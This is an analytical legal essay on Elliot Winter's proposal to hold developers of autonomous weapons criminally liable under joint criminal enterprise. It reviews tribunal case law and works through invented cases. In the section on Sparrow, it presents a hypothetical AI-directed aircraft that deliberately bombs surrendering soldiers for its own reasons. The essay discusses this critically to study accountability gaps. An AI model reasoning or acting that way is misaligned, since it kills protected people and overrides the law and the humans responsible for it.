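# Elliot Winter on holding software developers liable for war crimes by autonomous weapons through joint criminal enterprise

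## Why a killing by an autonomous weapon may leave no one to punish

Elliot Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, argues that courts can and should convict some software developers when autonomous weapons violate the laws of war. Winter relies on joint criminal enterprise, which makes people who contribute to a shared criminal plan liable for crimes that others commit. Its extended form, JCE III, which Winter uses, also covers foreseeable crimes outside the plan.

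Winter was then a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University in the United Kingdom. Three earlier articles by Winter, from 2018 and 2020, dealt with whether autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. They covered the principles of distinction (attacking only fighters and military objects), proportionality (causing no civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain) and precaution (taking care to spare civilians, for example by warning them). In the 2021 article, Winter considers whom a court could hold responsible after a violation has happened. If there is no such person, there is an accountability gap, which some writers call a responsibility gap. Winter is concerned that people who expect no consequences may feel free to deploy machines that cannot follow the law (p. 52).

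### What turns a killing into a war crime

Winter uses the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who launches it does not choose the individual target. A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is not autonomous if its pilot decides what to hit.

A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which an individual bears criminal responsibility. A prosecutor has to prove both an act and the state of mind that the crime requires, called the mental element or *mens rea*. Suppose a gunner shells a house and kills the family inside. The killing was intentional if the gunner meant to kill them, reckless if the gunner realised that civilians might be inside and fired anyway, and negligent if the gunner never considered that possibility but a careful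 gunner would have checked.

The harm is identical in all three versions, but the legal outcome may differ. Winter illustrates this (p. 75) with the law of England and Wales, where murder requires intent but negligence used to be enough for certain driving offences. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), notes that crimes of combat, such as attacking civilians, have the high bar of direct intent, though Bo expects autonomous weapons to push the law towards standards based on knowledge and risk.

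Guilt would be easy to assign in some cases involving autonomous weapons. A soldier who uses one to massacre civilians is guilty in the ordinary way, and so is a commander who orders it. Winter also cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's example of an operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed. That operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Guilt is harder to assign when people deploy a weapon in good faith and it then picks an unlawful target.

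### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the moral problem in *Killer Robots* (2007), fourteen years before Winter's article. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the system did not malfunction or receive confused orders. It understood the situation and had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the attack would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge at once.

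The stipulation rules out the reply that the deaths were an accident. It also limits the argument to machines that learn from experience and act on goals of their own. Sparrow leaves open how far real weapons will ever fit that description, and he sees no new ethical question in a "fire and forget" missile that merely steers itself.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the killing. Killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow also argues that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecution becomes pointless and wars are likely to be fought more brutally. Sparrow accepts that individual accidents will sometimes leave no one to blame, but objects to a type of weapon that typically has this result,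 and puts anti-personnel mines in the same class.

Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmers if they were negligent, but gives two reasons why they may not have been. First, the manufacturer may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, and more important in Sparrow's view, a system that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and at some point this breaks the link between their work and the outcome. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

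Disclosure only moves the blame from the developer to the user, so it leaves a gap in responsibility only if the user also has an excuse. The argument from autonomy better explains the gap, but it treats two kinds of ignorance as one. A developer who cannot predict which unlawful attack a weapon will make may still know that it is likely to make some.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and the same could be true of an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon. Sparrow grants that the comparison works if "autonomous" only means unpredictable. But the appeal of these weapons is that they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence what such a weapon does without determining it, and the less they determine, the less fair it is to punish the officer for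 the weapon's choices.

The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. One could confine it, fine it if it earned wages, or destroy it. For Sparrow, none of this would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight in place of soldiers.

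Child soldiers show how an agent can fall between these categories. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. This is true however reliable the child is, and a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects increasingly capable weapons to fall between the categories in the same way, and finds it hard to imagine them going on to become responsible agents.

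Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future, because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow does not deny that an army could designate the officer as responsible and punish accordingly, but claims that doing so would be unjust.

Sparrow also doubts that a rule requiring human approval for every strike would last. Combat is speeding up, enemies can jam communication links, and a state that dropped the requirement would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

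### The legal version of the gap

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a related argument about criminal law. A machine can perform the act that a war crime requires, such as directing fire at civilians, killing a soldier who is surrendering or launching a disproportionate attack. But it lacks moral agency and so cannot form the necessary intent, which would leave a criminal act without a guilty perpetrator. International tribunals generally try only human beings in any case, and a machine would learn nothing from being punished.

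Human Rights Watch thinks that direct responsibility, which applies to those who carry out, plan or order a crime, would usually not cover the people behind the machine. A commander who deploys the weapon has not ordered the particular attack, and an operator is unlikely to have foreseen it. Either would be guilty only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers might also neither intend nor foresee what it does. Guilt would also be hard to prove, because the operator and programmer could each blame the other, and there would often be many programmers. The organisation also doubts that command responsibility, a superior's liability for the crimes of subordinates, would fill the gap.

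How much of this is right depends on how strictly courts interpret the mental element. Few operators or developers would ever be guilty if courts required a deliberate plan to kill civilians. But if knowing of a serious risk and accepting it is enough, Schmitt's operator is guilty and some developers might be too.

Sparrow makes a moral claim about whom it would be fair to blame, while Human Rights Watch predicts whom the courts could convict, and the answers can differ. A statute that made commanders guilty of every unlawful strike by their machines would close the legal gap but worsen the injustice that troubles Sparrow. A developer who knowingly delivered a dangerous targeting system might deserve punishment and still escape it under existing law. Winter's proposal mainly answers the legal claim, but it also has to be fair to the developers it would convict.

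To prevent the gap from arising, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument and national law. They did not trust narrower limits on use because even generally responsible militaries had used cluster munitions widely in populated areas. Defenders of those weapons had argued that armies could fire them lawfully at military targets in empty desert.

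No such treaty exists. States have discussed the issue for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the September 2026 final report of the convention's expert group as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and that Peru's ambassador had proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028.

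The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva the following month, did not adopt that plan. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. An earlier reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared from the text overnight. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. So for now, any accountability for these weapons has to come from existing law.

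### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has questioned whether this problem is new. In a 2023 article to which Bo replies, Heller points out that human soldiers also kill civilians without committing a crime. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank lacks the mental element of a crime, as does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. The law treats such deaths as non-criminal accidents. Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than this existing one. Heller thinks it may well be smaller, because he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

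Bo concedes that the gap is real and that prosecutions over the conduct of hostilities are scarce, but disputes that anyone should accept this as a fixed baseline. Bo attributes the scarcity partly to law that concentrates on intended harm, partly to a lack of political will, and partly to the belief that mistakes in war are inevitable. Calling something a mistake can also hide failures of a whole system. An analyst may feel that the commander demanded an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander believes that the intelligence was sound, so each can feel blameless when civilians die.

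Bo also doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller relies on. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. More fundamentally, armies mostly use artificial intelligence together with people, so human and machine errors influence each other.

Heller's objection is strong against the cases that Human Rights Watch stresses, in which a weapon strikes civilians whom nobody meant to harm. Bo's reply gives reasons to think that the gap is hard to measure and that better law could reduce it, but does not show that autonomous weapons would widen it in those cases. The objection is much weaker against Sparrow's example, because the aircraft made no mistake, and a human pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers could be put on trial.

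### Why Winter turns to the developers

Winter wrote, at page 72, that there were no examples yet of offensive autonomous weapons being deployed. That has since become less clear. Bo discusses systems used in Gaza and Ukraine, including Israel's Lavender, that help to identify and nominate targets. A source told the magazine +972 that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. Because a person still approves the strike, such a system falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, though Bo notes that developers could modify such systems to work without approval.

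Campaigners went further in November 2026. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quoted an Amnesty International official as saying that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said, in a statement that Løvold quotes, that the technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". Her statement included artificial intelligence "in the targeting cycle", a broader category than weapons that attack on their own. Neither speaker identified a particular autonomous strike in these remarks. When Bo wrote in 2025, there had been no prosecution for a war crime involving autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting.

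Many people help to put an autonomous weapon on the battlefield. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, listed programmers, the makers and sellers of hardware, procurement officials, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and political leaders. Winter focuses on the programmers (pp. 55–56) because soldiers and commanders are losing influence over targeting decisions, as the 20-second check illustrates, and programmers are gaining most of it. Winter argues that criminal responsibility should follow that influence.

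Sparrow thinks that greater autonomy separates a weapon from its programmers, whereas Winter regards the weapon's conduct as the result of their programming. Winter's description fits well if developers finalise and test the weapon's behaviour before release, but Sparrow's worry has more force if the weapon keeps learning in the field.

Even if a developer had influence, a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element of the crime. Winter accepts that developers have little or no motive to write code that violates the law, so a conviction would normally have to rest on risks they knew about and accepted.

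## Winter's five criteria for convicting a developer

A developer who knows that a weapon may kill civilians, and accepts that risk, is not automatically guilty when someone else uses it unlawfully. The prosecution also needs a mode of liability, a legal rule about what connection to a crime makes a person guilty of it. Winter sets aside more familiar routes, such as aiding and abetting, and turns to JCE III, which judges developed to deal with people who had joined in driving civilians from their homes.

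### The killings in Jaskići

The doctrine took its modern form at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court for the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. On 14 June 1992 Duško Tadić and other armed men entered the Bosnian village of Jaskići. They separated most of the men from the other villagers, beat them and took them away. After the group left, the women found five men dead, four of them shot in the head, but nobody could say who had fired.

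The trial judges acquitted Tadić of these killings because a different armed group might have carried them out. On appeal, the ICTY (1999) held that the only reasonable conclusion was that his own group had killed the victims. The appeal judges then had to decide whether Tadić was guilty of murders he might not have committed himself. The tribunal's statute covered people who planned, instigated, ordered, committed or aided a crime, but did not mention shared plans. The judges reasoned that a person can also "commit" a crime by taking part in a common purpose, and looked for support in trials held after the Second World War.

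One of those trials concerned three captured British airmen whom a German captain sent through the streets of Essen under escort. He ordered the escort, loudly enough for a crowd to hear, not to interfere if civilians molested the prisoners. The crowd beat the airmen and threw them off a bridge, and all three died. A British military court convicted three civilians who had joined in, although the prosecution could not prove that any of them had struck a fatal blow. The court had no judge advocate to state the law, so the ICTY inferred the principle from the lawyers' arguments and the verdicts. It concluded that people who meant only to ill-treat the prisoners were guilty of the killings because they could have foreseen the deaths.

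The judges applied the same reasoning to Tadić. His group wanted to rid the Prijedor region of non-Serbs, not to kill them all. But killings were a foreseeable result, and Tadić took part knowing they were likely. The judges found him guilty of all five killings.

### Three categories, and a misreading of Stakić

The ICTY sorted the earlier cases into three categories. In the basic form, JCE I, everyone intends the crime but they play different roles, as when one person shoots a prisoner and another keeps passers-by away. JCE II covers organised systems of ill-treatment such as concentration camps, where staff know what the system does and intend to further it. JCE III covers crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying it out. In the judges' example, a group sets out to remove people from a town at gunpoint and one of the victims is shot dead.

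Winter passes over JCE II because developers do not run camps, and passes over JCE I (pp. 59–60) in the mistaken belief that the appeals judges rejected it in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milomir Stakic* (2006). The judges rejected "co-perpetratorship", a separate theory that the trial judges had used instead of JCE (paras 58–63), and reaffirmed all three categories of JCE (paras 64–65). They found Stakić, who had been the leading civilian politician in Prijedor, liable under JCE I for persecution, deportation and forcible transfer, and under JCE III for murder and extermination (para. 104). Their requirements for JCE I also do not include "joint control" over the crime, which Winter thinks developers would lack.

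The mistake matters little, because there is a better reason to leave JCE I aside. JCE I requires the accused to intend the crime, and the developers Winter has in mind do not want civilians to die. Under JCE III, it is enough that they foresaw the deaths and took the risk.

Winter divides the JCE III test from the Stakić appeal into five criteria (p. 61). There must be a common criminal purpose, and someone must have committed a crime outside it. That crime must have been a foreseeable consequence of the purpose. The accused must have been aware of the risk and acted to further the purpose. The criteria come from the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals because the International Criminal Court does not use JCE III, whose status in customary law is disputed.

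### Criterion 1: a common criminal purpose

The plan must amount to a crime or involve one. As Winter notes (p. 62), a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. In Stakić's case, the purpose was to drive Bosnian Muslims and Croats out of Prijedor and establish Serbian control. Participants need not have agreed on such a purpose beforehand, since it can arise on the spot and judges can infer it from the facts.

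Most of the leading cases concern ethnic cleansing, but Winter argues that almost any war crime would qualify, including plunder or the wanton destruction of a town. Developing an autonomous weapon would not qualify, because although states must review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, the law does not generally forbid them to develop one that fails the review (pp. 63–64).

The accused must also belong to the group that shares the purpose. The group needs no formal structure, and its participants need never have met, according to a ruling of the UN tribunal for Rwanda that Winter cites. Winter thinks military programmers would easily qualify, because they wear a uniform and work within a chain of command. For defence contractors, a court might look at how often and in how much detail they communicated with the armed forces. The clearest case would be an employee of the arms company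 BAE Systems on secondment to the British Ministry of Defence. Commercial developers, whose products may end up in countries they have no connection with, would usually fall outside the group (p. 65).

But belonging to an army does not mean sharing a criminal purpose. Winter suggests that military developers' common purpose would probably be to prepare to fight an enemy (p. 65), which is lawful and so would not meet the criterion. In Tadić's case, the ICTY required an intention to take part in the group's criminal purpose and to further it (para. 228). The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the remaining work of the two UN tribunals, confirmed this in 2019, in the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. The accused must intend the crimes that form part of the common purpose, according to the IRMCT's collection of rulings *Natural and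 foreseeable consequences* (para. 433). Winter does not list this intention among the five criteria, but a prosecutor would have to prove it.

### Criterion 2: a spin-off crime by someone else

Winter calls the further crime outside the common purpose a "spin-off crime". In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, for example, the common purpose was to rid Srebrenica of its Bosnian Muslim inhabitants, and the judges convicted Krstić of the murders, rapes and beatings that accompanied it (p. 67). In Stakić's case the spin-off crimes were killings in detention camps, on convoys and during attacks on non-Serb areas. The trial judges put the dead at more than 1,500.

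Winter expects the spin-off crime in autonomous weapons cases to be a breach of distinction or proportionality more often than murder or torture. The prosecution would have to prove the act and the mental element of the direct perpetrator, usually the operator or commander. If that case fails, the case against the developer also fails (pp. 67–68).

Prosecutors can sometimes prove that someone committed the crime without identifying that person. The court convicted Tadić without knowing who had fired the shots, but four men had bullet wounds to the head, which left little doubt that someone had meant to kill them. A court can infer much less about anyone's state of mind from the wreckage of a car attacked by a machine, so the prosecution would need evidence of what the operator or commander knew.

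The direct perpetrator may even be an outsider. In the appeal of Milan Martić, a Serb leader in Croatia, extracted in the IRMCT's *Joint criminal enterprise*, the judges held that members of an enterprise can be liable for an outsider's foreseeable crime if one of them used the outsider to carry out the common purpose. But they overturned his conviction for an attack in which armed men burned ten houses in the village of Cerovljani. The evidence suggested only that the Yugoslav army had given those men weapons, which was too weak a link (para. 192). By the same reasoning, supplying an autonomous weapon to another force would probably not be enough to link that force's crimes to the supplier.

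### Criterion 3: a foreseeable consequence

The convoy killings in Prijedor show how judges decide what was foreseeable. The authorities under Stakić had set up an "Intervention Platoon" that included men with criminal records and others recently out of jail, and assigned it to escort unprotected civilians. The trial judges held that anyone who entrusted civilians to such a unit accepted the "reasonable likelihood" that they would come to grave harm. The ICTY appeals judges relied on this finding (para. 94). Foreseeability did not require predicting which prisoner would die or on which journey.

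Winter also relies on the Rwanda tribunal's *Ntakirutimana* appeal, where the judges wrote that expelling people at gunpoint might foreseeably lead to deaths. That passage carries less weight because the judges were only illustrating the categories of JCE, and only the basic form was relevant to the case (para. 463, extracted in the IRMCT's *Three categories of JCE*).

The risk does not have to be high. In 2009 the trial judges in Karadžić's case required proof that he had foreseen the further crimes as probable. The appeals judges disagreed and held that a possibility is enough if it is "sufficiently substantial" to be foreseeable, though a remote scenario is not (para. 18 of the decision, among the IRMCT extracts).

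Many developers write code before anyone has formed a criminal plan, and it is hard to foresee the consequences of a plan that does not yet exist. Winter therefore proposes different starting points for the three classes of developer (pp. 70–72):

- **Military programmers:** courts would presume that they foresaw violations, because they are likely to know the common purpose and because current weapons cannot reliably comply with distinction and proportionality.
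- **Defence contractors:** there would be no presumption either way. They know that their work has a military use, but their access to information varies too much.
- **Commercial developers:** courts would presume that they did not foresee violations. Someone who writes an anti-malware program has little reason to expect it to end up in a weapon. The prosecution could rebut this presumption with evidence.

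The presumption against military programmers would change the law. Winter tests foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the accused's position would have expected. But in the *Kvočka* appeal, which concerned a detention camp, the judges stressed that participants in a large enterprise may know very different things. The prosecution had to prove that the particular accused knew enough to foresee the crime (para. 86, in the IRMCT extracts). Presuming this knowledge because a programmer serves in the military would relieve the prosecution of part of that burden. The case for the presumption would also weaken if autonomous weapons became better at telling civilians from fighters than Winter judged them to be in 2021.

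Developers might reply that nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. The legal scholar Neha Jain, whom Winter quotes (p. 72), regards this uncertainty as the main barrier to accountability. Winter answers that machine learning may make weapons more predictable than soldiers, and cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and won 99.8% of its games against other programs. This is weak evidence, because Go has fixed rules and involves no civilians, and a program that nearly always wins can still make surprising moves. Winter makes a better argument in a brief aside, where he suggests that instability may itself be a foreseeable risk. A developer who knows that a targeting system is erratic is in much the same position as an official who sends criminals to guard a convoy.

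### Criterion 4: awareness of the risk

The accused must have been aware that the crime might happen and have willingly taken that risk. It is not enough that the crime was foreseeable. Lawyers call this mental state *dolus eventualis* or advertent recklessness, and the ICTY stated in *Tadić* that it requires more than negligence (para. 220). A court would therefore have to acquit a developer who should have noticed the danger but didn't.

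Stakić's position provided ample evidence of awareness. He led the body that set up the camps, and the judges found that he knew about the many killings there and the guards' impunity. A programmer is unlikely to leave such public evidence, so Winter proposes looking at which part of the weapon each developer worked on (pp. 76–78). Critical functions are those that can kill or injure, such as targeting. Work on non-critical functions, such as navigation, communications and fuel monitoring, would rarely suggest that a developer knew of the risk.

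People who work on critical functions tend to see them fail. A programmer who teaches software to recognise uniforms will learn what confuses it. Winter compares this with an agricultural system that can misidentify a weed after a beetle has eaten part of a leaf. Programmers who automate estimates of civilian harm will know how unreliable the data can be on factors such as the strength of nearby buildings and the number of civilians in the area.

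A developer's type of employer may help the prosecution while the type of work hurts it, or the reverse. A navigation programmer in the air force would face the presumption of foreseeability, but the prosecution would struggle to prove awareness. A contractor who works on targeting would not face the presumption, but awareness would be easier to prove. The developer's function is only evidence of awareness, since a navigation programmer who had read reports of mistaken attacks might know the danger well, while a targeting programmer whose managers withheld those reports might not.

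The prosecution must prove that the developer knew about the common purpose as well as the weapon's defects, because the spin-off crime has to be a possible consequence of that purpose.

### Criterion 5: a significant contribution

Writing software is lawful, but that is no defence under JCE III. In Tadić's case the ICTY held that assisting the common purpose is enough, even if the assistance is not itself one of the crimes in the statute (para. 227). In a 2015 appeal among the IRMCT extracts, the judges repeated an earlier ruling that participants are not excused because they were carrying out their job's "routine duties" (para. 1615).

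The law was less settled on how much a person must contribute, as Winter shows (pp. 81–82). In *Kvočka* (2005) the appeals judges held that the contribution need not be substantial, though a substantial one might help to prove the mental element. In a 2006 Rwandan case, the trial judges accepted any participation, however insignificant. The ICTY trial judges in *Milutinović* (2009) required at least a significant contribution, a standard they took from a 2007 appeal. Winter prefers this standard because it spares people whose part was negligible.

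The *Milutinović* judges looked at what the accused did, how efficiently they did it and whether they tried to obstruct the plan. A leader's approving silence could count as a significant contribution. Winter thinks most developers are too easy to replace for their silence to be enough, so the prosecution would have to show an active contribution.

At one point Winter writes that developers who meet the other four criteria are guilty if they made a significant contribution "to the software" (p. 84). This is too broad because, according to the IRMCT extracts, the contribution must be significant to the crimes for which the court holds the accused responsible (para. 303 of the *Simba* appeal). A developer may write half of a weapon's code without advancing a plan to expel civilians.

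### Proving who did what

Hundreds or thousands of people may work on a complex piece of software. Companies in different countries write parts of it at different times, sometimes for unrelated products, and others later combine and revise them. This makes it hard to trace a particular failure to a particular person. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, after Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on decisions by public officials.

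Winter proposes two kinds of record (p. 84). Each weapon would carry a device like an aircraft's black box, an idea from the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues, so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. States would also list everyone who contributed to the weapon and what they did, like the credits of a film, and companies that supplied software would keep their own lists. Winter doubts that states would do this on their own but thinks they might agree to do it together (p. 85).

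These records would help most with the second and fifth criteria. The black box could show what the weapon detected and when it fired, and investigators could use the list to find the people who built the relevant component. Neither would show whether those people knew of a criminal plan or meant to further it. To prove that, a prosecutor would need messages, test reports and witnesses, as in any other conspiracy. The list would be less useful if the fault came from training data that many people had collected than if it was in a few lines of code with a known author.

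### Case A: an expulsion and three programmers

In Case A, an invented example, a state's forces agree to expel the civilians of a district but do not plan to kill them. One participant, an operator, releases an autonomous weapon to deal with any armed resistance, knowing that it confuses civilians with fighters. The weapon attacks a car and kills a family.

The expulsion is a criminal purpose, and the killings are outside it. This operator, like the one in Schmitt's example, is probably guilty of an indiscriminate attack. If a court instead required proof that the operator wanted to kill civilians, the second criterion would not be met and none of the programmers could be guilty under JCE III.

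Suppose a military programmer heard about the expulsion at a briefing and adapted the targeting software to help the operation succeed. This programmer shares the criminal purpose. The deaths were foreseeable even without Winter's presumption, because the software had mistaken civilians for fighters in tests. The programmer had seen the test results and so was aware of the risk, and the adapted software contributed significantly to the operation. A court that accepted Winter's criteria could convict the programmer.

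A contractor on secondment to the same team tested the software's ability to recognise targets. Daily contact with the soldiers makes it plausible that the contractor belonged to the group, but does not prove it. If the contractor attended the briefing and carried on in order to help the expulsion, the case is almost as strong as the one against the military programmer. If the contractor instead believed that the weapon was for defending a border, the first criterion is not met, and the contractor could not foresee the consequences of an expulsion that nobody had mentioned. The test results would prove that the contractor knew about the defect but not about the plan, and even if the testing helped the operation, the contractor would not have done it for that purpose.

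The third programmer works for a commercial company and wrote navigation software that the forces bought off the shelf. The programmer had no contact with them and no part in their plan. Winter would presume that someone in this position could not foresee the killings, and work on navigation gives no reason to infer awareness. The software could have made a large practical contribution, since the weapon may have needed it to reach the district. But the programmer did not write it to further the expulsion, and a court should acquit.

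If the forces had planned only a lawful attack on enemy fighters, the military programmer would escape liability under JCE III too, even if the test results were the same and the same family died.

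## Which killings the criteria miss, and whether courts would apply them

In Case A, the forces were already committing a crime when they released the weapon. Sparrow and Human Rights Watch worried mainly about killings during ordinary fighting, and two more invented cases test Winter's criteria on such killings.

### Case B: a lawful attack with a well-tested weapon

An army lawfully attacks an enemy trench. The operator releases an autonomous weapon that has passed thousands of trials, many involving soldiers who surrender by raising their hands or waving a white cloth. The enemy soldiers come out through smoke to surrender, carrying a wounded man on a stretcher. The weapon mistakes the stretcher for a rocket launcher and kills them all. Nobody in the army knew it could make this mistake.

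A prosecution of the programmers under JCE III would fail for two reasons. The common purpose was to capture a trench, which is not a crime. There was also no spin-off crime, because the operator neither wanted to kill surrendering soldiers nor knew of a real risk that they would be killed. The second problem would remain even if the attack had been part of an expulsion.

The result is the same if one programmer knew about the stretcher problem and hid it. Because the operator is innocent, the programmer also escapes liability, even though only the programmer deserves blame.

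A machine's reasons cannot replace the mental element of a human perpetrator, so supposing that the machine understood what it was doing, as Sparrow did, does not help either.

### Case C: a lawful target and a reckless operator

The same army wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a market. The operator has read a report that the weapon sometimes mistakes people carrying tools for people carrying rifles. The ammunition is about to be moved, so the operator releases the weapon even though the market is open, and it kills six porters.

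This operator may well be guilty of a war crime. The programmer who wrote the report worked on targeting, knew about the defect and expected the army to use the weapon near civilians. But the army's purpose was to destroy a depot, so there was no common criminal purpose, and the programmer is not guilty under JCE III.

### Whether preparing for war can be a criminal purpose

Winter states the rule that decides Case C: a legal plan that later goes awry is not enough (p. 62). Other passages are hard to reconcile with this rule. Winter describes military developers' purpose as preparing to engage enemy forces (p. 65), and later imagines a military developer who helps to teach software to recognise enemy combatants (p. 80). The software goes into an autonomous weapon, which kills a civilian. Winter writes that the developer may feel innocent, but "JCE III would take a different view". Nobody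 in this example has planned a crime, so the developer would be innocent under the rule on page 62.

Winter's examples on page 71 come closer to a criminal purpose. They are invading another state, unlawfully occupying its territory and carrying out a targeted killing. But a targeted killing can be lawful in war, for example when the target is an enemy commander. An unlawful invasion may amount to the crime of aggression, but the ICTY had no power to try that crime, and the ICC can convict only people who can control or direct a state's actions, which few programmers can do.

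In a 2004 decision in the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Radoslav Brđanin, extracted in the IRMCT's *JCE 3*, the appeals judges wrote that the accused must have joined an enterprise "to commit a different crime" (para. 5), and gave the example of an agreement to transfer people by force.

The later *Šainović* appeal (2014) shows why this matters. When Serbian officials argued that the mental element of JCE III was too weak, the judges answered that a participant already intends to further a criminal purpose (para. 1558). Someone who has chosen to commit one crime has less reason to object to being held liable for a worse one they foresaw. Without that first choice, courts would be convicting people merely for foreseeing that a crime was possible. The rule could then cover almost anyone who supplies an army with rifles, since it is foreseeable that some soldiers may misuse them.

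Autonomous weapons could fall within the rule if commanders and developers agreed to send a weapon into crowded towns, all knowing that it could not tell civilians from fighters. The plan itself would be criminal because it involves indiscriminate attacks. But the civilian deaths would then be part of the plan, so the natural charge would be JCE I, and JCE III would be left for further crimes such as the killing of prisoners. The prosecution would also have to prove that the group agreed to attack in this way and did not just hope that the weapon would work.

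### Whether recklessness makes the operator guilty

Winter writes that the second criterion is met if an officer orders the use of an autonomous weapon and it breaches distinction or proportionality, "whether by design or by accident" (p. 67). In the same paragraph, Winter requires proof of the officer's mental element. These statements are compatible only if "accident" includes harm that the officer did not want but recklessly risked, since a pure accident, as in Case B, is not a crime.

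The law of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) supports a conviction in Case C. War crimes must be committed "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly, as Crootof notes in *War Torts* (2016, p. 1350), citing the ICTY's 1998 *Delalić* judgment. ICTY trial judges took the same view in 2003 when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. They held that recklessly attacking civilians was wilful but that negligence was not enough.

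The ICC is stricter, because Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, the appeals judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. An operator who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of killing the porters is reckless, but does not know that they will die.

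The definitions of the crimes lead to the same result. The Rome Statute punishes intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. It does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so even Schmitt's operator might have a defence under the Statute.

| | Common criminal purpose | Operator's guilt under ICTY law | Operator's guilt at the ICC | Programmer's guilt under JCE III |
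|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Yes, the expulsion | Probable | Doubtful without near-certainty of civilian deaths | Possible |
| Case B | No | No | No | No |
| Case C | No | Probable | Unlikely | No |

### How predictable a trained weapon is

Case B depends on a mistake that nobody foresaw. Winter expects few such mistakes, citing both AlphaGo's win rate and its "conservative" style of play. Winter argues that if autonomous weapons turn out to be about as predictable as human soldiers, they will cause no great difficulty for the foreseeability test (p. 73).

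Later research on Go suggests the opposite. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged. A strong amateur later won with the same trick. KataGo's high win rate against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness, and an enemy in war has every reason to look for weaknesses like it.

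Crootof expects failures even from careful armies. Testers cannot anticipate every situation, and the designers of a neural network may be unable to explain its decisions afterwards. Crootof also draws on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually have accidents. People are among those parts, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When the plane stalled over the Atlantic, the stall alarm stopped while the stall was at its worst and sounded whenever the pilot began to correct it. The pilot concluded that the correction was wrong, and all 228 people on board died.

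Greater predictability might not help Winter's argument. In Stakić's case, harm was foreseeable because the men guarding the convoys had criminal records. A developer has less reason to expect a crime from a weapon with an excellent record, and so can cite that record as a defence. The prosecution's case is strongest when the weapon fails in known conditions.

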